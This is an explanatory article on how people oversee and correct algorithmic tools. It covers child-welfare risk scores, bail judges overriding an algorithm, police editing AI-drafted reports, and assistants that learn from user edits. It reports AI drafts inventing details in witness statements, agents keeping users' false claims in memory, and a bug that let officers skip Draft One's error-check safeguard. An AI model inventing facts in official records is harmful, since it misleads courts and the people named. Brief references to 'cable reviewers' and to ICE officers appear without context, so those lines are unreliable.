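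A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. The team could look up a score for each child in the first group, but the same screen showed no score for children in the second. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

The score predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. The predicted chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The model did not use the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Teams did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

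Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records, which the model had not used. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%, so chance could explain this result. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

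An earlier draft of the paper also counted 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where workers did not use the tool. The February 2026 version leaves them out. It also corrects a software error that had made the narrowing of health gaps between groups look highly significant. The estimates still suggest that the tool narrowed these gaps by half or more, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change.

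### Using a score without following it

When they had the score, the teams investigated different families, but not more of them. Suppose each group contains 100 children, ten of whom are in serious danger, and a team can investigate 30. The team reaches four of the ten without the score and six with it, so the number of endangered children it misses falls from six to four. The children it doesn't investigate will then come to less harm as a group, although the team has done nothing for them.

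Grimon and Mills found that, among children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although this result was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% without it.

Teams investigated children with high and low scores at nearly the same rate, with or without the tool, so extra investigations of high-scoring children are not the explanation. Teams had good reasons to depart from the ranking. A call may not describe anything that legally counts as neglect, and county staff had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

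The score seems to have changed what the teams discussed. When they could see it, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". A team that sees a score of 17 knows at once that the family has a long history, and can ask what has changed. If a school repeats last month's complaint about dirty clothes, and an investigator has just visited, another visit may add little. But the history makes it more worrying if the school reports something new, such as a violent ex-partner moving back in.

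The gains came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the idea that the score spared people the work of piecing together a family's past, but Grimon and Mills can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's history. The tool improved decisions but did not significantly shorten discussions.

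They also simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, teams with the score did at least as well, though the difference was not statistically clear. The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated.

Without the tool, teams in the trial investigated Black children with below-average risk scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with such scores, but when they had the tool, the rates were similar. These results are uncertain because the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

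### Results from two other counties

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a trial of similar size in Northampton County, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. It tested a later decision, when supervisors choose which investigations need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' case records included a risk score and others did not.

The score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Children also had fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors had the score. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

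Supervisors in Northampton therefore moved closer to the model's ranking, whereas the Colorado teams used the score without investigating more high-scoring children. The fall in later reports is encouraging but hard to interpret. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that neighbours or teachers would have reported, so some of the fall may result directly from the extra placements. Later reports are also a noisy measure of harm. In Colorado, injuries fell without a clear change in repeat reports.

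*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found more modest results in a county in the western United States, where the software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations, the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk reports and to use a less intrusive kind of investigation more often. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time.

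### Measuring a judge against an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where an algorithm gives the judge a risk score and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. By law, that decision should depend only on the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

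Angelova and colleagues compare misconduct among the defendants a judge releases with misconduct among those the algorithm would release at the same release rate. The release rates have to match because a judge who releases almost nobody will have a low misconduct rate without being a good predictor. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or get arrested. The algorithm would have released the 700 with the lowest risk scores. If fewer than 18% of those 700 would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

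This comparison runs into the selective-labels problem. The judge detained some of those 700 low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers get round this by using other judges. The court assigns judges to cases almost at random, so all of them see similar defendants, but some are more lenient. Their decisions about the low-scoring group might look like this:

| Judge | Share of low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
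|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 14% |
| B | 90% | 15% |
| C | 95% | 15.5% |
| Projection | 100% | 16% |

The more defendants a judge releases, the higher the misconduct rate. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives a misconduct rate of 16%, an estimate of what would have happened under the algorithm. The first judge's rate of 18% is two percentage points worse.

The result depends on the last row, which is an extrapolation. The researchers got similar results with different kinds of line and with a more cautious method that extends the data only as far as the most lenient judge and sets limits for the remaining defendants.

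On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random.

Judges may care about more than the average rate of misconduct. One might accept a few more missed court dates to prevent a single violent crime. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and for a measure that weighted each by its cost to society. The results were again similar. A judge with some other aim could still look worse than she is, but the law in this city does not allow most other aims.

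### What the better judges did

The better judges released about as many people as the weaker judges, overrode the algorithm about as often, and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, but far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

To find what separated the better judges from the weaker ones, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from only the information the first algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, so they must have been using something useful that was not in the data. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added from outside the data was mostly noise.

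Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to stronger predictors. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. ICE officers' objections to low-risk ratings had likewise jumped after their union endorsed Trump, which had no bearing on the risk posed by the people they were assessing.

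In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better ones paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. They also relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as counselling or treatment. Judges may not describe their reasoning accurately, but these answers fit the court records.

### Why the results differ

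Part of the contrast comes from what the studies compared. The child protection trials compared people who had a score with people who did not, while the bail study compared judges who had a score with the score alone. Suppose officers make 30 mistakes in 100 cases on their own and 22 with a score, while following the score alone would lead to 20. A trial like those in child protection would show that the score cut mistakes by about a quarter, while a study like the one on bail would show that the officers' discretion added two. Both findings would be correct, and the bail judges may well have done even worse before they had an algorithm.

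Still, the Colorado teams seem to have done at least as well as the score alone, and most of the judges did not. The best-supported explanation is a difference in the information they had. The Colorado model had no data on the new allegation, which alone may determine whether the law requires an investigation. The county kept the model's inputs narrow partly so that workers would know what they had to add. The Allegheny workers had heard the call and could read the correct records. Bail judges also have information that their algorithm lacks, but nobody has told them which parts of it predict misconduct, and most seem to rely on the wrong ones.

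Team discussion may also help. A Colorado team must decide unanimously, so a member who distrusts a family because of its address has to persuade the others, whereas a judge decides alone. The tool reduced some disparities more in larger teams, although the county did not assign team sizes at random. Discussion cannot explain the Allegheny results, because workers there handled calls individually before a supervisor reviewed their recommendations.

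Time may be a factor, though none of these studies tested it. An Allegheny worker spends 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, while bail hearings in many US courts last only a few minutes, which gives judges less chance to check their first impressions.

Feedback does not explain the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call workers never learned what happened to the families they had or hadn't referred for investigation, yet they coped well with the wrong scores. Judges may hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but they can't learn how the people they detained would have behaved. The weaker judges' reaction to violent cases suggests that occasional dramatic news can make decisions worse. A regular report on all of a judge's cases, including those that went well, might be more useful.

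### Overrides as training data

A developer who treats every override as a correct label assumes that the officer was right and the model wrong. In the bail courts, this would train the model on many of the judges' errors. Suppose ten judges each detain 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. Nine of them choose no better than chance, and 15% of the people they detain would have missed court or committed a crime if released. The tenth chooses better, and the figure for the people she detains is 40%. If the developer labels all 1,000 as people who would have missed court or committed a crime, 825 of the labels are wrong. Keeping only the best judge's overrides would still leave 60 wrong labels out of 100.

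Random mistakes may partly cancel out over many cases, but shared habits, such as the cable reviewers' caution, do not. If most judges distrust out-of-state addresses, a model trained on their decisions will learn the same pattern. It could also learn to treat racial groups differently. The local news site Hell Gate reports on a study in which New York City judges departed from their release tool's recommendations more often for Black and Hispanic people.

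Even the good overrides in Allegheny could have damaged the model if it had been retrained on them. Suppose the faulty queries show 1,000 families with no earlier reports. This is true of 800 families, and workers investigate 200 of those 800. The other 200 families have histories that the fault has erased, but workers can see the records and investigate 120 of them. A model trained on these decisions learns that families with no history need investigating 32% of the time. That is too high for the 800 families, whose rate is 25%, and too low for the other 200, whose rate is 60%. The right response was to repair the queries. If workers had recorded why they overrode low scores, repeated notes such as "four earlier reports" might have exposed the fault sooner.

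An override can also be right without contradicting the model's prediction. A Colorado team may decide not to investigate a child with a score of 20 because an investigator visited last week. The model predicted the risk of foster care, while the team judged whether another investigation would help. Training the model to treat that child as low-risk would make its predictions of foster care less accurate. A developer who wanted the model to learn from such decisions would first have to change what it predicts. Allegheny County changed what its tool predicts for a different reason. According to the county's research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), later versions dropped the prediction of repeat reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

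A judge's agreement with a recommendation is also an unreliable training label. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. The results suggest that recommendations changed the personal risk judges faced in making a decision. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if something goes wrong. Her agreement then partly reflects that sense of protection, and a model trained on it would be learning from the effects of its own recommendations.

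The outcome after an override is usually a better label than the override itself. When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, the court later learns whether that person returned. When a call worker sends an investigator to a family with a low score, the investigator may find an injury or nothing at all. Following the model would have left these outcomes unknown. Overrides in the other direction reveal little or nothing. If a call worker decides not to investigate a family with a high score, the county may hear about the child only if someone calls again.

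Training only on released defendants also introduces bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show that ordinary bail algorithms, which are trained this way, can treat white and Black defendants differently even when their true risk is the same. They correct for this using the near-random assignment of judges in New York City, much as the bail study does. Other agencies could make such corrections possible by assigning cases to officers at random. They could then also estimate which officers' overrides improve on the model, although assessing an officer who makes only a few dozen overrides a year would take a long time.

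## Police officers who edit AI-drafted reports

Police officers use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera company Axon, to write first drafts of reports, which they then edit. The software often did not keep those drafts, so nobody can tell which errors officers corrected and which they introduced. Researchers could assess the bail judges' overrides, by contrast, because they had both the algorithm's recommendations and the judges' decisions. Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time, but a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no significant saving.

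### How Draft One writes a report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. As Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, it can influence everything from detention before trial to plea bargains. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), who describe the Manchester trial in *No Man’s Hand*, and the digital rights group EFF explain how an officer produces one with Draft One:

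1. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera.
2. The officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest.
3. A language model from OpenAI turns the transcript and these details into a narrative, following Axon's instructions.
4. The officer fills in or deletes bracketed placeholders, which mark where to add observations, and corrects the rest of the draft.
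5. The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that he or she has reviewed and edited it, then copies the text into the department's records system.

The placeholders matter because the model works only from what the microphone picked up. If a man has a cut above his eye and nobody mentions it, the cut won't appear in the transcript. Training in Manchester therefore encouraged officers to describe aloud what they saw and did.

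The microphone can also pick up background sound. In Heber City, Utah, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Any officer who reads the draft will catch an error this obvious.

Axon says the tool can insert deliberate errors for officers to find and require them to add a minimum amount of their own text. EFF reports that a software bug let officers get around such safeguards at least three times. Even when the safeguards work, planted errors test only whether officers catch the kinds of error Axon plants. An officer might spot an absurd sentence but miss a wrong street name.

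### No measurable saving in Manchester

Axon has advertised a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* notes that this figure came from officers' own estimates. Axon told Proof News that the tool had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. More recently, Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported Axon's claim that Draft One cuts report-writing time by about half.

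The Manchester trial used times from the records system instead. In spring 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They had registered their hypothesis and main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. For each of 755 reports, they counted the minutes between an officer opening a new report and submitting it for review.

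The table gives the average time without AI and the estimated change with it. The 95% confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
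| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

The first row, the registered analysis, is weak evidence on its own. A few reports took very long, perhaps because officers left them open while doing other work, so the interval includes both a very large saving and a substantial loss. The other rows are much more precise, but dropping long reports could hide a benefit if the tool helps most with those.

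The most useful analysis kept all 755 reports but measured proportional changes, so that a few extreme times counted for less. It estimated a 2% reduction in time, with an interval from a 20% reduction to a 20% increase. A reduction of half, let alone 82%, is therefore very unlikely to have occurred in Manchester, though one of 10% remains possible. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

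The trial covered one department and took place soon after officers had watched a 17-minute training video. Adams told the broadcaster KQED that the result was "in one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current version may make fewer mistakes.

The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after its own three-month trial and decided not to keep Draft One. According to EFF, the deputy police chief said that reviewing the drafts reduced the time saved, and that officers had to add things that were visible on camera but that nobody had mentioned aloud. This was the department's judgement, not the result of a randomised comparison.

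### An extra 18.5 minutes in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary, in England, tested a different tool, the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA), on the harder task of documenting officers' video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the interview and drafts a witness statement, a risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer edits the statement, then the victim reads and signs it.

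Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) report in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* that version 1 of ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. That average combines two very different kinds of call:

| Extra minutes with ADA | Investigations | Non-crime calls |
|---|---|---|
| Video call | 6 | 2 |
| Administration afterwards | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 54 | 14 |

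The average is 18.5 minutes if about 11% of calls are investigations, and the evaluators say the same share of calls needed a statement. ADA seems to have added nearly an hour in the cases where it had to generate the most text.

These figures are less reliable than Manchester's. Officers had used ADA in too few real incidents to draw firm conclusions about writing time, nobody had assigned incidents at random, and the developers were still changing the software. The evaluators call the evidence on productivity inconclusive. They also suggest that longer calls could mean officers were taking more care to get the information they needed.

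The drafts give a clearer idea of what took up the time. ADA invented details, such as a description of a woman's height and hair. In one case, the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, while ADA wrote that he took it and ended her emergency call. Both versions are plausible, so an officer has to remember the interview well or go back to the recording. A statement must also sound like the witness, and ADA tended to use phrases such as "ceased his attempt". Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that a diligent officer might rework half the text in their examples.

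The time saved varied between officers. One with dyslexia reported "huge" savings and found it easier to pay attention to the victim without having to take notes. Officers who wrote well saved less because they spent longer correcting the draft. An average effect near zero, as in Manchester, could hide similar differences between officers.

### Why the tool can feel faster

After the Manchester trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers for *Writing at the speed of hype*. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. But users' ratings of its effect on speed did not differ significantly from those of the control group, so the favourable opinions may have come as much from expectations as from experience.

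Matthew Barter, the Manchester police lieutenant who worked on the trial, gave Proof News another explanation. Officers have "a lot less thinking to do" when they start from a draft, and that may feel like saving time. Less mental effort helps an officer at the end of a night shift, but it does not free up time for patrol.

Another reason for the gap is that people time different things. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that the tool produced a draft in eight seconds, when he would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing. The eight seconds don't include reading and correcting the draft. Besides the narrative, officers must also fill in entries for each victim, witness, suspect and piece of property. Many already use templates for routine narratives.

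Suppose a report takes 50 minutes, 30 on these entries and 20 on the narrative. A tool that cuts the narrative time by 82% saves about 16 minutes, or a third of the total. If the officer spends 12 minutes checking the draft, the saving falls to about four minutes, too little for the Manchester trial to have reliably distinguished from zero. An officer asked about "report writing" might think only of the narrative and honestly report a large saving.

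Axon has a separate tool, Form One, for the entries. The planning tool saved time on similar fields in its test, but Form One slowed down some officers in Lafayette, Indiana. Techdirt quotes emails obtained by Forbes in which an officer complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because he had to correct so many errors. Axon said that Lafayette had early access to the product. The complaints are too few to judge how Form One performed across the department, but they show that corrections can easily take more time than a tool saves when the saving is small.

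### What supervisors notice

AI drafting might still be worthwhile if it saves officers no time but produces better reports. To test this, Axon had 24 experts rate 60 reports that officers had written alone and 60 that they had edited from Draft One drafts. The experts did not know which were which, according to Axon (2024). The company's summary, Axon's *Draft One* quality study overview, says the AI-assisted reports were better in terminology and coherence and similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but does not list accuracy among the qualities compared.

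In 2026, Adams and other researchers published an independent test in which 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports from a randomised trial. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. Officers had drafted 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One, according to the civil liberties group ACLU. The supervisors did not know which 20, and gave 354 ratings in all.

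Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038), a difference that would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the dimensions were independent. They probably aren't, since a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything.

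The accuracy result is also less certain than it appears from its p-value alone. With six independent measures and no real differences, there is about a one in four chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the footage. Still, accuracy is the most important measure for a document that may decide whether someone faces charges, and the result does not support the claim that AI improves it.

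The supervisors marked the AI-assisted reports down for completeness but approved about 22% of reports in each group. If the ratings were evenly spread, only about 90 concerned AI-assisted reports, so a difference of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Still, a department can't assume that its supervisors will stop the weaker drafts.

The supervisors also could not tell which reports involved AI. Their detection score (AUC) was 0.50, no better than guessing. A department that wants to know whether a report involved AI therefore has to record this when the officer writes it.

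### What disappears with the first draft

EFF found that Draft One kept no record of the draft text, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. One of Axon's product managers said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In a criminal case, the defence may be entitled to see earlier versions of a report.

Suppose an officer tells a man, "Your wife says you pushed her," and he answers "yeah" while she is still talking. He may be admitting it or only showing that he is listening. There are four possible combinations of draft and final report:

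| First draft | Final report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| He admitted pushing her | He admitted pushing her | The officer missed the model's error |
| He said "yeah" as I spoke | He admitted pushing her | The officer introduced an error |
| He admitted pushing her | He said "yeah" as I spoke | The officer corrected the model |
| He said "yeah" as I spoke | He said "yeah" as I spoke | Neither made an error |

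Without the first column, the top two rows look the same, and so do the bottom two. Someone who listens to the recording can find the error in the final report, but can't tell whether to retrain the officer or fix the software. Generating a new draft can't replace the original, because a language model can produce different text from the same audio and Axon may have changed the model since.

A department also needs the deleted draft to measure how well the tool works. Without it, the department can't count the model's errors, calculate the share its officers catch, or find out whether the model misreads "yeah" more often when people speak with a particular accent.

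According to EFF, the activity logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but not what the officer edited. Some departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette told EFF that such reports were "not searchable", but the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it required in each one.

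Officers in Hertfordshire logged ADA's mistakes and passed them to the developers, who quickly fixed several, including one that replaced swear words with asterisks. Other errors then appeared, which the developers traced to the fixes. This was a manual learning loop, and the new errors suggest that the developers needed to retest old cases after each change.

Keeping drafts creates extra work for officers, as Axon acknowledges in its remark about disclosure. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect each Hertfordshire case that goes to court to involve at least three additional documents, which officers must disclose and, if prosecutors ask for them, redact and supply. This work should be counted when calculating the tool's savings, but it is a poor reason to destroy a draft that could show where a false statement came from.

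### What California requires departments to keep

California's governor signed a law on these reports, SB 524, on 10 October 2025. Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, sets out its main requirements:

- The report must state that an officer used AI to write it.
- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
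- An audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and the video and audio footage behind the report.
- The AI draft does not count as the officer's official statement.

While the bill was still before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply because it did not retain first drafts. Departments in California therefore need a tool or settings that retain them. Utah already required officers to disclose their use of AI.

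The law makes it possible to fill in the first column of the table above, but as Ferguson describes it, nobody has to make the comparison. A department could store every draft for years without learning anything from them. Comparing the final report with the first draft would also mix the officer's changes with the model's if the officer had generated a second draft and edited that one.

Even a complete record of edits would need interpretation, because not all edits correct the model's mistakes. Some add details the model had no access to, such as "he had a cut above his left eye", and others only change the style. The department would still have to check a random sample of reports against the footage to find errors that officers overlooked.

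As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have said publicly that it trains a model on officers' edits to reports. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, a podcast from the research institute RTI International, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer says that vendors use policing data to tailor their models, but he doesn't mention edits. According to EFF's description of Draft One, Axon could not easily have learned from edits because it deleted the draft that the officer changed, though it might hold the final report if the department used Axon's records system. Keeping the drafts would make such training technically possible, as it is for some other writing assistants, but police reports contain sensitive information about victims and suspects.

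### When checking costs less than writing

The July 2026 paper *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that oversight conflicts with saving time, because to find an error in an AI's analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right answer or work it out. A reviewer who already knows it doesn't need the AI, and one who works it out repeats the task the AI was supposed to take over. The paper contrasts this with a narrow tool, such as a risk score of known accuracy, where the person adds context instead of redoing the calculation.

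This argument is strong when applied to a summary of 200 documents that the reviewer has never read. It is weaker for an officer's own report, because an officer who has just spent half an hour at a burglary already knows most of what the report should say but still has to write it.

Suppose the narrative is 600 words long. The officer can write it in 20 minutes or read it in two and a half.

| Minutes | Writing alone | Draft, checked from memory | Draft, checked against the recording |
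|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the narrative | 20 | – | – |
| Reading the draft | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Filling gaps and fixing errors | – | 7 | 7 |
| Finding ten details in the recording | – | – | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 9.5 | 24.5 |

Editing an AI draft takes half as long as writing the report alone if the officer relies on memory to check it. If the officer looks up ten names, times and quotations, editing takes longer than writing without looking anything up. But an officer who would also look up those details when writing alone would need 35 minutes, so the draft would still save more than ten minutes. The AI adds to the checking only where it creates doubts the officer would not otherwise have had, for example by inventing a plausible detail.

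The paper's dilemma therefore depends on how much of the draft reviewers can verify from what they already know, and how quickly they can look up the rest. Software that linked each sentence to the relevant moment in the recording could cut the 15 minutes considerably, but it would not help with events the camera missed or details the draft left out. Evidence from medicine suggests that time savings are possible but modest. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, cites a study in which AI tools that draft doctors' notes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, among doctors who had chosen to use them.

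Checking a draft from memory is also risky, because the draft can change what the officer remembers. ACLU (2024) gave this as one reason police should not use such tools at all. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. People who read the faulty report remembered the incident less accurately. Looking for errors or watching body-camera footage largely reduced the effect.

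The participants only read about the incident, so the memory of an officer who attended it may be harder to distort. But the finding makes the quick check in the middle column less reassuring. An officer who reads that the man took the phone may come to remember it that way and then confirm the sentence in good faith.

Adams suggests in the RTI podcast that officers outline or dictate what happened before the model writes a draft, and then edit every sentence. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird describe a competing product, Truleo, that already turns an officer's voicemail into a report. Five minutes of dictation would use up part of any time saved, but the officer could then check the draft against their own earlier account without searching through the footage. The dictation would also include what the officer saw, which the body camera's microphone can't record.

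## Assistants that learn from accepted, edited and rejected suggestions

Several language-model tools outside government already learn from ordinary use, unlike Axon's Draft One, which deleted its drafts. When a user accepts, edits or ignores a suggestion, that choice affects what the tool produces later. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, accountants and volunteers in writing experiments, not from officials.

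These tools learn in different ways:

| Mechanism | What the tool records | What changes | How soon | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preferences | A description of why the user edited a draft | The prompt for later drafts | The next draft | Delete the description |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether the user accepted a suggestion | The model's weights | Within hours | Restore an earlier model |
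| Retraining on corrected labels | The value the user entered | The model's weights | Overnight | Restore an earlier model, or fix the labels and retrain |

### From an edit to a stored preference

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that stores short descriptions of what each user seems to want, without changing the language model. Retraining a separate model for every user would be expensive and might weaken safety features that the developer had tested before release.

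Suppose a housing caseworker asks an assistant for a letter telling a tenant that a benefit has ended. The draft begins, "Your entitlement ceased with effect from 2 March owing to a change in your circumstances," and ends with a paragraph on how to appeal. The caseworker changes the opening to "Your benefit stopped on 2 March because you moved out." She also deletes the last paragraph, because this tenant has already appealed. CIPHER would then work as follows:

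1. Count the tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final letter.
2. If the count is above a set tolerance, ask the language model which preference would explain the edit. It might answer, "Plain sentences that give the reason. No appeal information."
3. Store this description along with a numerical summary of the request, so that the software can compare it with later requests.
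4. When the caseworker asks for another letter, find the most similar earlier requests, combine their descriptions and add the result to the prompt.

The first half of the stored preference is useful, but the second half is a mistake because the reason for deleting the paragraph applied to only one tenant. The next letter may omit the appeal information, and the caseworker may not notice because the letter looks complete without it. If she changes little in that letter, CIPHER treats the preference as correct and stores it again. The preference is written in ordinary language, so she could find and delete the mistake, but only if the software shows it to her.

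Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted different styles for different documents, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods that learned one preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35%. People took part only in small checks, and those who edited CIPHER's summaries followed preferences the researchers gave them.

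In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried simplified versions of such methods on simulated users and real people. The summaries improved after a single edit when GPT-4o acted as the user, but the researchers found no clear benefit with 30 people. One method seemed to improve over time, but they distrust that result because the eight people who used it mostly just cut sentences.

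When people revised summaries for children, their versions averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's revisions. In one case the model correctly inferred that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it did not record the length of either version, so later summaries did not get shorter.

The study was small, and newer models may infer preferences better. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for not changing the first summary. An office can't exclude staff who accept whatever the assistant writes, so a tool that learns from use would learn from them too.

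### Why a remembered correction may have no effect

Even an accurate stored preference may not change what a model does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that users had given to coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks in several steps. They then gave six models new tasks to which those corrections applied.

| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
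|---|---|
| No earlier corrections | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by ordinary memory software | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus checks on the result | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Checking the finished work helped more than choosing which rules to include.

The TellOnce software turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. The user's current instruction overrides any stored rule, and later feedback can revise or replace the rule. In tests with simulated users, agents with TellOnce broke fewer rules than those with any competing method, and did about as well on the tasks. TellOnce learns from what users say rather than from edits they make without comment, so it could handle the appeal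 paragraph correctly if the caseworker explained why she had deleted it.

False information can be harder to remove from an agent's memory than to add. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined agents that saved users' false claims as notes and relied on them in later conversations. Asking an agent to edit its notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. But even after two rounds of editing, the failure rate in later conversations fell only from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent, and three-quarters of the false claims were still in its notes. An office would therefore need a screen where staff can see and delete stored notes themselves.

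Storing more information about a user doesn't reliably produce answers people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer that used stored information in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. The latter figure was 49.3% when the prompt pushed the model to personalise more.

### Rewards for accepted suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next change to the code, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor uses programmers' choices to train the model itself through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward.

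In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

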